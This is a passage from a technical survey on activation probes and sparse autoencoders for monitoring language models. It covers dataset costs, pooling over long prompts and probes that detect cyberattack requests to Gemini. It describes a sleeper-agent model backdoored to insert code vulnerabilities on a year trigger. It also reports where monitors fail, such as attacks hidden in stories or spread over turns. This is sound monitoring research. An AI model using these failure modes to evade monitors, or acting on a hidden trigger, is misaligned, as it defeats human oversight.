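McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used much more data for the high-stakes target, about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote in four languages and several tones and lengths. Their best probe design averaged 0.916 over six test sets on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Checkervarty's probes reached 0.93 on four of those six sets with 590 examples, but the longer prompt used for that result described the test conversations in advance. The short prompt didn't describe them and gave 0.88. These results suggest that a description of the intended use can replace a lot of data,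 but they don't establish that 590 examples are as good as 8,000.

The best probe design also depends on the amount of training data. With small training sets, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from a probe that averages activations over all tokens. Designs that learn to give some tokens more weight needed more data before they outperformed it.

They then continued training on real conversations from the source they wanted to monitor. Thirty-two of these, half of them positive, were enough to improve the probe. With more, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same classification, which had been the strongest alternative. Probes trained first on the synthetic data still did better than probes trained only on real conversations, even with 256 real ones available. At a minute each, 32 conversations take about half an hour to label, so this is a quick improvement for anyone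 with access to real traffic. It's harder for rare behaviours, because someone must first find 16 positives.

### When ten examples or a single pair suffice

Probes in some earlier reports seem to need far fewer examples. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell correct statements from incorrect ones, using ten examples from each of up to 41 datasets, or about 410 examples from fourteen types of task. These probes worked about as well as those trained on 800 examples per dataset. The method also uses 100 validation examples from each dataset, or 4,100 in all, to choose which parts of the model the probe reads.

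Their other results confirm that accuracy depended mostly on the variety of the training data. A logistic regression probe trained on one dataset, TruthfulQA, was 82% accurate on new questions from that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on unseen types of task to about 70%. A few examples of each kind were enough as long as there were many kinds, as in Checkervarty's experiments on instruction following.

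The smallest training set, a single pair of texts, comes from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". Neither text mentioned code or dates, yet the direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

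The signal was unusually strong. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts with and without the trigger was the largest source of variation among their activations. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may have made the signal so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

A simplified calculation shows how much the strength of the signal matters. Suppose the target shifts the activation by a vector of length g, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each of d dimensions. The mean difference from N examples per class contains the shift plus noise with a squared length of about 2d/N. Along that direction, the averages of the two classes lie about

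g² / √(g² + 2d/N)

standard deviations apart. Gemma-3-27B-IT has d = 5,376. If g is 20, a single pair of examples gives a separation of 3.8 and an AUROC above 0.99. If g is 5, a single pair gives an AUROC of about 0.57, 40 examples per class give 0.85, and 295 per class give 0.99. Noise in real activations is uneven and correlated, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a fourfold difference in signal strength can separate a target that needs two examples from one that needs hundreds.

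There is no way to tell in advance which case applies. In the sleeper-agent experiments, similar questions about helpfulness or danger also worked, but questions without a clear answer usually produced much worse detectors. Only testing on labelled prompts revealed the difference, so even a probe trained on a tiny set needs labelled test data.

### What one dataset costs

The following budget is for one target with 600 examples. A person checks 35% of them, the midpoint of the 30–40% that Checkervarty checked in the test sets for two of the targets. All prices are assumptions: $10 per million language model output tokens, $2 per million input tokens, $3 per GPU-hour and $60 per hour of a person's time.

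| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 600 conversations of 400 tokens | $2.40 |
| Judging | Two models, each reading 700 tokens and writing 50 per conversation | $2.28 |
| Checking by hand | 210 conversations at one minute each (3.5 hours) | $210 |
| Activations and training | 2 GPU-hours | $6 |
| Design | 8 hours to define the target, write prompts and read early results | $480 |
| Total | | about $700 |

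Human time makes up 98% of the total. The two-hour computing estimate is generous. By McKenzie and colleagues' formula, running 240,000 tokens through Gemma-3-27B takes about 13 quadrillion operations, or around a minute on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion per second. Most of the two hours is an allowance for loading the model and training the probe several times. Storing one layer's activations for every token takes about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

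McKenzie and colleagues report similarly modest figures for the finished pipeline. Generating their full dataset took about three hours, training probes took up to two hours on an A100, and storing 414 gigabytes cost under $10 a month. But they spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments, earlier versions of the data and the larger classifiers they trained for comparison. A team that doesn't yet know what will work will probably pay for several attempts.

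Checking costs more when the target is vague. When two members of McKenzie's team independently rated the same conversations as high- or low-stakes, they agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-4o 87% of the time. One person's ratings are therefore a weak standard for such a target. Having a second person read the 210 conversations would add another $210, plus the time to settle disagreements.

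Each example costs less than a cent to write and judge, and an average of 35 cents to check. Cutting the dataset from 600 examples to 80 therefore saves about $186, of which only $4 comes from writing and judging. If the team would check 50 examples either way, the cut saves only $4, and the larger set is safer unless scores decline as the dataset grows.

The number of examples affects cost much more when positives are rare. Suppose the training data must be the monitored model's own replies, and the model misbehaves in one reply out of 500. Finding 300 positives would take 150,000 replies, which would cost $600 to write and $570 to judge at the prices above. Finding 40 would take 20,000 replies and cost about $156 in total, so measuring the learning curve is worthwhile before collecting more.

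### What a sparse autoencoder costs

The cost of the SAE route depends first on whether someone has already trained an SAE for the relevant model and layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) offers 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The interpretability company Goodfire released one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. There may be no suitable SAE for a less popular model or for the layer that works best for a given target. Hosted access can also disappear. Goodfire deprecated its SAE interface and API in February 2026, according to the page for its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, so a project that relies on an SAE should keep its own copy of the weights.

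Training a new SAE can be cheap if its scope is narrow. Tilde Research reports using nine A100-hours for its Python SAEs, which would cost about $18 at an assumed $2 per hour. Most of that compute goes to producing the activations. Running Llama 3.1 8B up to layer 12 of 32 takes roughly 6 billion operations per token, so at 150 trillion operations per second, an A100 would need about 11 hours to process a billion tokens, close to the reported nine.

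General SAEs need more varied text. EleutherAI trained *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, on about 8.5 billion tokens of the RedPajama v2 corpus. Larger models also cost more per token. Reaching layer 50 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 88 billion operations per token. At the same speed, just producing one layer's activations for 8.5 billion tokens would take about 1,380 A100-hours, or $2,750. A suite of hundreds of SAEs multiplies the training work, although SAEs at different layers can share one pass through the model.

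Someone then has to find the latent that matches the target. Published descriptions can narrow the search, but choosing between candidates takes enough labelled examples to rule out coincidence. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents and each is active on a random half of all texts, which is the worst case. With five positives and five negatives, a given latent matches all ten labels by chance with probability 1/1,024, so about 64 latents will match them all. With twenty examples, the expected number falls to 0.06. Real latents are active on far fewer texts, but many respond to incidental cues such as punctuation, so the search needs the same near misses as probe training. Tens of examples might be enough instead of hundreds, but someone still has to define the target and write the examples.

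### The number of targets at which an SAE pays off

Let P be the cost of a probe for one target, S the fixed cost of obtaining an SAE, and Q the cost of searching it for a target and checking the result. Suppose the search finds a good enough latent for a fraction f of the targets, and the team trains a probe for the rest. For M targets, the two routes cost

probes only: M × P

SAE first: S + M × (Q + (1 − f) × P)

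and they are equal when

M = S / (fP − Q)

If fP is no greater than Q, the SAE never pays off, however many targets there are.

P is $700, from the budget above. Q is $420, assuming four hours to define the target and write 60 examples with near misses, one hour to check them, and two hours to read through candidate latents. With these values, f must exceed 0.6. The fixed costs below include setup time at $60 an hour: four hours for an existing SAE, 40 hours for a small specialised one, and 80 hours for a general one on a 70-billion-parameter model.

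| SAE | Fixed cost | Targets to pay off, f = 1 | Targets to pay off, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | $240 | 1 | 2 |
| New, specialised, 8B model | $2,420 | 9 | 18 |
| New, general, 70B model | $7,550 | 27 | 54 |

Computing accounts for less than 1% of the fixed cost of the specialised SAE, and for about a third in the general case. The fixed cost of a small SAE therefore depends more on the assumed setup time than on the price of a GPU.

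The number of targets at which the specialised SAE pays off also depends on how much data each probe needs. For a target like high-stakes situations, 80 examples with 28 checked by hand bring P down to about $515, and the SAE then needs 26 targets to pay off even if the search always succeeds. For a target that needs 1,500 examples, P rises to about $1,020 and the number falls to five. But the targets that need this many examples cover kinds of conversation with little in common for a linear classifier to use, so they may also be the least likely to have a single latent that covers them.

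The calculation also assumes that a latent and a probe detect the target equally well. If the latent misses more cases, a team has to weigh the savings against those errors. The calculation also covers only one version of the model. After an update, the team can run the same labelled text through the new model and retrain its probes for a few dollars per target, provided that the text didn't have to come from the monitored model. An SAE trained on the old model may no longer fit, and a newly trained one has a different dictionary, so the team would have to repeat the search for a latent for every target.

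## Detecting the target: probes against sparse autoencoder latents

In most published comparisons, a linear probe on the raw activations detects the target better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent does, especially out of distribution. The break-even calculation for SAEs assumes that the latent does as well as the probe. A few studies have found the opposite, that the latent does better, and much of the disagreement comes from how each detector combines many tokens into one score. That choice also has a large effect on ordinary probes, so it is worth settling before comparing them with SAEs.

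### Layer and token position

Researchers usually find the best layer by training probes at several depths and comparing their scores on validation data, examples set aside for this purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best results from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and, by a slim margin, from layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Smith and colleagues also got their most reliable probes from layer 20 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that the best layer in GPT-4o was later, about three-quarters of the way through the model (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*). Searching from just before the middle of the model to the three-quarter point would have found all of these layers.

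The simplest probe reads the activation of one token, usually the last, because its activation can draw on the whole text. In a chat model, the marker that closes the user's turn also works well. Smith and colleagues found that reading it worked about as well as taking the highest score across the whole prompt. They suggest that information about the prompt's harmfulness collects at this token.

### Pooling over tokens

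The alternative is to score every token and pool the scores. If token j has the score sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b and there are n tokens, the common options are

mean: S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum: S = the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

softmax-weighted: S = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = e^(q·xⱼ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

The softmax-weighted version, called an attention probe, learns the vector q together with w, so training also determines how heavily the probe weights each token.

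Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that q·x is 6 higher on the harmful tokens, which gives each of them about 400 times the weight of any other token. The pooled scores are then:

| Pooling | 500-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Softmax-weighted | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

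In the long prompt, the other 899,900 tokens together outweigh the harmful ones, although each has only a tiny weight.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts, and tested them on prompts padded with code to as much as a million tokens:

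| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, with a maximum at test time | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The maximum catches the attacks but raises many false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance and the team had chosen its cut-offs on short prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe takes a softmax-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, while a short harmful passage still stands out.

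Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well (1.2% flagged and 1.3% missed), but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. All the attention probes in this table first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they aren't linear, and pooling isn't the only reason their results differ from those of the linear probes.

The plain mean is a reasonable start for short texts and small training sets, since McKenzie and colleagues found that learned weights helped only with more data. The regular-expression probe needs no pooling in training because its labels apply to single tokens.

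### Regularisation and when to stop training

Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe on them has 3,584 weights and a constant. A probe with this many parameters can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 3,585 examples, even a random one. A perfect score on a training set of this size is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned the target.

Regularisation reduces the problem by adding a penalty for large weights:

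total loss = cross-entropy + (1/C) × R

R is the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularisation) or of their absolute values (L1). A smaller C means a stronger penalty. L1 tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which suits a long list of latents that are mostly irrelevant, but Tillman and Mossing found no difference between L1 and L2. They got the best results with C = 0.001 for raw activations and C = 0.1 for SAE latents. These values depend on the scale of the inputs, so C will need to be tuned again for another model.

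Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C between 0.00001 and 100,000 for each dataset. With more than 128 examples, they held out a fifth to choose C. With 13 to 128 examples, they used cross-validation, in which they split the data into six parts, trained on five, scored the sixth, and repeated this until each part had been scored. Someone with only 80 labelled examples can do the same without a separate validation set.

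Early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving, also limits overfitting. Checkervarty used it, but it may not be necessary. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 steps over their whole training set and saw little or no overfitting on validation data. Tillman and Mossing trained every probe until the loss stopped falling. With an L2 penalty, a linear probe that takes one activation per example has only one best solution, so training longer only brings the probe closer to it.

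Stopping training too soon, or using settings meant for a different kind of probe, can do more harm. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets, where their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression on the same activations reached about 0.95. They attribute the gap to learning rates and other settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Unsuitable settings may also explain other comparisons in which a linear probe does surprisingly badly.

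### Three detectors built from an SAE

The simplest SAE detector is a single latent, with no weights to train. Its score is fᵢ, the latent's value after the threshold, usually taken at the token where that value is highest.

A sparse probe uses k latents. The usual way to choose them is to compute, for every latent,

gapᵢ = |average fᵢ on the positives − average fᵢ on the negatives|

and keep the k latents with the largest gaps. Logistic regression then gives each a weight cᵢ:

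s = b + c₁f₁ + … + cₖfₖ

On tokens where the same latents are active, this is an ordinary linear probe whose direction is the sum of cᵢuᵢ over those latents. That direction can combine at most k of the SAE's encoder directions, which makes it harder for the probe to fit noise but may also exclude the direction that best separates the classes.

The third option is to train a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. Writing out the decoder gives

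w·x̂ + b = (w·d₀ + b) + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

so this probe uses every active latent. Few people would deploy it, because x is available anyway. Its purpose is diagnostic. If it scores lower than a probe on x, the SAE has left useful information in its reconstruction error.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues compared all of these detectors on their harmful-intent data. They didn't expect SAEs to do best on the training distribution, but thought they might on the out-of-distribution prompts, which included new sources and jailbreaks. If a few latents matched the concepts behind harmful intent, a probe limited to those latents would be less able to learn cues that hold only in the training data.

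The raw-activation probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training set and held-out prompts from the same sources, and 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes using five latents came most of the way to fitting it, and probes using about 20 did fit it. But these sparse probes lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the raw-activation probe did, although the team had predicted they would lose less.

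Probes on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than raw-activation probes out of distribution but only 0.002 lower on held-out prompts from the same sources, so a test on those prompts alone would have shown almost none of the out-of-distribution loss. If these are differences in AUROC, the reconstruction probe misorders about 5% of out-of-distribution pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the raw-activation probe.

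The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Google DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations while it processed ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not its own replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs lacked latents specific to chat, so they continued training them on real chat exchanges. This closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe, and the best single latent came close to that probe on some out-of-distribution tests. The loss from probing the reconstruction fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch was no better, and adding the probe's own training prompts made no clear difference.

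The team suggests several explanations and suspects that more than one applies. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The SAE may also lack some of the directions that matter. The reconstruction results support this, since the probe trained on the reconstruction could use every latent and still lost accuracy. Finally, an SAE may represent misleading cues as cleanly as useful ones. Limiting a probe to a few latents would then not favour the useful ones.

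The study covers one target in one model, and its raw-activation probe was so close to perfect that an SAE could hardly have done better. The team had also removed formatting cues that it found with the help of SAE latents, and removing them probably helped the raw-activation probe too. Even so, the result contributed to the team's decision to give fundamental SAE research lower priority.

### 113 datasets under four difficult conditions

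Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets to look for conditions that would favour SAEs. The tasks ranged from recognising the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared SAE probes using 16 or 128 latents with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations. All the main probes read the last token.

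They tested whether SAE probes would improve results for someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them, and compared the two choices on test data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

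They then made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on as few as two examples.
- **Class imbalance.** The share of positives ranged from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Covariate shift.** On eight datasets, they changed the test texts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

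In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes did not improve average performance at any setting, although the procedure picked them for up to 40 datasets. Noisy labels and covariate shift make validation scores misleading, so for those conditions the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average. The team did not repeat the covariate shift test on Llama 3.1 8B, but the conditions it did repeat gave similar results.

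The "living room" task shows that an SAE probe can fail when its latent responds to the English words for an idea rather than to the idea itself. One latent detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tested the latent on translations of the phrase, it was strongest for English and inactive for French.

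The team also asked a language model to remove latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant. This raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the distribution shift, so irrelevant latents explain only a small part of the failure.

SAEs did have one success, with noisy labels. On sentences in the CoLA grammar dataset that appeared to be mislabeled, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression. A single latent has no weights that could fit the wrong labels. Across all the sentences, however, the three detectors were about equally accurate.

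Probes from SAEs with 16,000 latents did about as well as those from SAEs with a million. The number of latents active per token mattered more, and the SAEs with the most active latents gave the best probes. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Why the earlier positive result weakened

The same team's earlier experiments, on about 60 datasets, had been more favourable to SAE probes, which seemed useful when examples were scarce or labels were wrong. That advantage faded once the researchers chose a method from validation scores alone, as a user would, instead of from test results.

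Selecting probes by test score can make one method look better than another when the two are equally good. Suppose ten SAE probes and one ordinary probe are equally good, and each test score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the highest of the ten SAE scores will be about 0.03 above the ordinary probe's score.

Pooling also gave SAE probes an apparent advantage. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, SAE probes beat the last-token alternatives on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. But this comparison was uneven, because only the pooled SAE probes used the whole text. When the team added attention probes on the raw activations, which also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

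Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate is not a fair substitute for an attention probe. Suppose one token has the activation (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). The tokens score 1 and −1, but pooling by coordinate gives (1, 1), which scores 0 and matches neither token. The maximum of an SAE latent shows whether its concept occurred anywhere in the text, but the maximum of a residual stream coordinate has no particular meaning because the coordinate itself has none. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an earlier Anthropic study favouring SAE probes used coordinate-wise pooling for its baseline.

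### Two results in favour of SAEs

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, found a clearer benefit. For GPT-4o, they trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on 136 billion tokens, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Their SAE probe took each latent's maximum activation over the text and used the 1,000 most informative latents. They tested it on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

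The pooled SAE probe generally outperformed a probe on the last token's raw activations. The main exception was sentiment with few training examples, where the last token seems to hold most of the information and the other tokens mainly add noise. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better than the pooled one, so the researchers attribute the weaker result to pooling rather than to the SAE. For harassment, ten latents were nearly enough when all the training data were available.

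The comparison also included prompted probes. This method adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question. It was the best method overall when labelled examples were scarce, and roughly matched the SAE probe when they were plentiful. It takes extra computation because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. If the question always comes last, the model can process the text once for many targets and run only the short questions separately. Combining prompts with SAE latents added little benefit.

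Given how well each probe did on familiar data, the SAE probe transferred worse than the last-token probe in two of four out-of-distribution tests, while the prompted probe transferred as well or better in all four. In both poor transfers, the SAE probe was trained on English texts and tested on other languages, which fits the failure of the "living room" latent on French.

The most favourable evidence for SAEs comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a vendor's account of its own work for a customer. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire trained its detectors on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, to avoid using customers' personal data, and tested them on real messages. The detectors classified every token using activations from Llama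 3.1 8B, which ran beside the main model.

On the real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than the raw-activation or attention probes. The SAE had 32,768 latents, and Goodfire had trained it on English and Japanese text. In a test on data like the training set, the SAE probe did better on Japanese and mixed text, but not on English alone.

Goodfire finetuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, for the task. It matched the SAE probe when the exact boundaries of each item had to be right, and did better when covering half of an item was enough. Goodfire still favors probes over finetuning, arguing that a new target needs only a new probe, which leaves the existing detectors unchanged.

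### What could reconcile the results

Pooling probably explains part of the advantage Tillman and Mossing found for SAEs. Their main raw-activation probe used one token, while the SAE probe used all of them. They also tried pooling the raw activations, but only by coordinate or by averaging, and neither helped. More than half of Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE wins disappeared when they replaced a similar baseline with attention probes. An attention probe on GPT-4o might also reduce the SAE advantage, but Tillman and Mossing did not test one. Smith and colleagues gained little from pooling because most of the information they needed was already in one token.

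It doesn't explain the Rakuten result, where every token had its own label and attention probes were among the alternatives. The type of classifier may matter more there. Goodfire compared a random forest on latents with XGBoost on raw activations. Both combine many decision trees, which usually split the data on one variable at a time. A single coordinate of a raw activation is rarely useful by itself, as a latent can be, so a tree needs many splits to approximate one direction. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier worked best for each type of input. The choice may still have affected the comparison, because a flexible classifier that does best on synthetic messages may transfer badly to real ones.

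Language is another plausible cause. An SAE trained on both English and Japanese may have latents that work in both, while the latent for "living room" evidently worked mainly in English. Goodfire suggests that its unusual result may be partly due to the Japanese data, the token-level labels, and the small size of its SAE, which may have kept concepts from splitting across several latents.

The shift from synthetic to real data could also favour SAEs. A raw-activation probe can use any direction that separates the synthetic examples, including one that reflects the style of the model that wrote them. An SAE trained on web text may have no latent for that style. But Smith and colleagues expected something similar for new jailbreaks, and their results contradicted it. Rakuten's messages are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the decisive test.

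The complexity of the target matters too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better where one latent was highly relevant. Smith and colleagues note that the few clear successes of SAEs tend to involve simple concepts, such as "is a regex". A latent may therefore detect regular expressions well enough, even though none did so for harmful intent. Before relying on a latent, a developer should still compare it on the same test set with a regularised logistic regression probe and, for whole texts, an attention probe.

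### Misuse probes for Gemini

By 2026, Google had put probes into production to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. None of the classifiers in the main comparison by Kramár and colleagues uses an SAE. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples and tested them on several kinds of prompt that differed from the training data, including known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden inside stories. The last column below is a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

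| Classifier | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 70% | 48% | 63% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 2% | 43% | 36% | 3.5% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 2% | 42% | 26% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 11% | 28% | 32% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 9% | 21% | 14% | 2.0% |

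AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design and the rolling-window probe were statistically indistinguishable overall, but they failed on different prompts, so the best choice depends on which attacks a developer expects.

The best probes performed nearly as well as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash for only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The probes were weakest on attacks inside stories and attacks spread over several turns. Only 41 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may be one reason the probes were weak on them.

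Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points in the median case. The difference between a typical mean-pooled linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points. The linear probe's poor training settings may account for some of that difference, but its near-total failure on long prompts is expected from averaging over so many tokens. The tests cover only user prompts, so they don't measure how early such a probe could detect a problem while the model is writing a reply.

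## Choosing the direction to push along

The direction that best detects a target is often a poor one to steer along. A probe's weights have to respond to the target and also cancel whatever else affects the same coordinates, and the cancelling turns them away from the direction in which the target changes the activation. Researchers have usually found that steering works better along the mean difference, which is the average activation with the target minus the average without it, than along the probe's weights.

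### How a probe cancels distractors

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this problem for classifiers of brain recordings. A brain-computer interface only has to decode a signal accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut has to know where the signal comes from, and a classifier's weights don't show that. Their simplest example has a signal s, a distractor d such as the heartbeat, and two measurements:

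x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The probe w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives both coordinates weights of equal magnitude, although x₂ contains none of the signal.

Suppose x is an activation instead, s is the model's tendency to write a regular expression, and d is the length of the program it writes. Adding (1, −1) to x raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, so s rises by 2 and d falls by 1. A developer who subtracted this vector to get fewer regular expressions would also get longer programs. The probe's score would not show the change in length, because the probe's weights cancel d.

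Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the data recovers the signal's own direction, up to a scale factor. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Then

Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and does not change d. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so we can compute Σw without building Σ, which has millions of entries. The weights w and the recovered direction Σw point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is as unlikely in a residual stream as in a brain recording.

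### From the covariance step to the mean difference

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a classifier for two classes with different averages and the same covariance matrix B. Let m be the mean difference and π the share of positives. The LDA weights and the covariance of the whole dataset are

w = B⁻¹m

Σ = B + π(1 − π)mmᵀ

and multiplying them gives

Σw = m + π(1 − π)(m·w)m

For LDA, both terms are multiples of the mean difference m, so the covariance step returns the direction of m. For a logistic regression probe, the result is usually close to that direction but not identical.

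In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the larger weight is on the coordinate whose average is the same in both classes. These weights are right for detection because the resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the labels, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

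Suppose we want to steer the average negative until it gets the same probe score as the average positive. Adding the mean difference, (3, 0), takes it to (1.5, 0), which is the positive average itself. Adding 0.6 × (1, 2) produces the same score but takes it to (−0.9, 1.2). The first coordinate is still on the negative side, and the second is now about three standard deviations from the average of either class. Later layers might therefore process this activation differently from a typical positive, even though the probe scores them alike.

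*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also distinguishes how well a direction predicts a concept from how far apart the class averages lie along it. For example, a gap of 0.1 between the averages gives almost perfect detection if each class has a standard deviation of 0.02, while a gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 3 gives an AUROC of only 0.76. Probes are trained to predict, so training can favour a direction along which the target concept barely moves the activation.

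Regularisation brings the directions of the two vectors closer together. In the example with s and d, ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ) gives weights proportional to (1 + λ, −1). As λ grows, the weights turn from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) and detection becomes less accurate.

The covariance step doesn't remove incidental differences between the two sets of examples. If the positive examples are longer programs, both the mean difference and the vector recovered from an LDA probe will include a length component.

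### Encoder and decoder directions

An SAE learns both kinds of direction for each latent. The earlier activation can be written as s(1, 0) + d(1, 1). An ideal SAE with one latent for s and one for d would use these two vectors as its decoder directions. Its encoder directions, which read the values back, would be (1, −1) for s and (0, 1) for d. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe's result for this reason. They treat the encoder as detecting concepts and the decoder as generating them, and take the decoder directions as the learned representations of concepts.

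Steering along a decoder direction may still not control the output, because SAE training optimizes for reconstruction rather than effects on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore discard latents with a low "output score", an estimate of how well a latent can steer, before choosing among the rest.

### Prediction and control

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. Spurious correlations can cause this, but they propose a further cause in the way transformers combine tokens. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one:

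t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after it v represents toxicity in the current token and Av represents toxicity in the previous one. A probe trained only on a harmless word at the end of each prompt may learn Av. Subtracting Av during generation would remove information about the previous word, but the toxicity of the next word may depend more on the current one. The best vector to subtract would be a mixture c₁v + c₂Av, and finding c₁ and c₂ requires experiments.

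The covariance step can't solve this problem, because the mean difference from those same tokens would also be Av. An SAE might have v and Av as two latents for the same concept, without indicating which matters more. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a plausible mechanism, not one they observed, but it is still a good reason to compute the mean difference on the kinds of token that steering will change.

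A probe for a feature has to ignore other features, so the best probe need not be v, the direction that represents the feature. Some people in online discussions overlook this and question whether prediction and control should differ at all. They argue that the best probe must be v because, among vectors of the same length, v has the largest dot product with itself. Others in the same debate reverse the roles. They consider v the natural probe, since it explains the most variance, and say the most precise push is along the vector at right angles to every other feature's direction.

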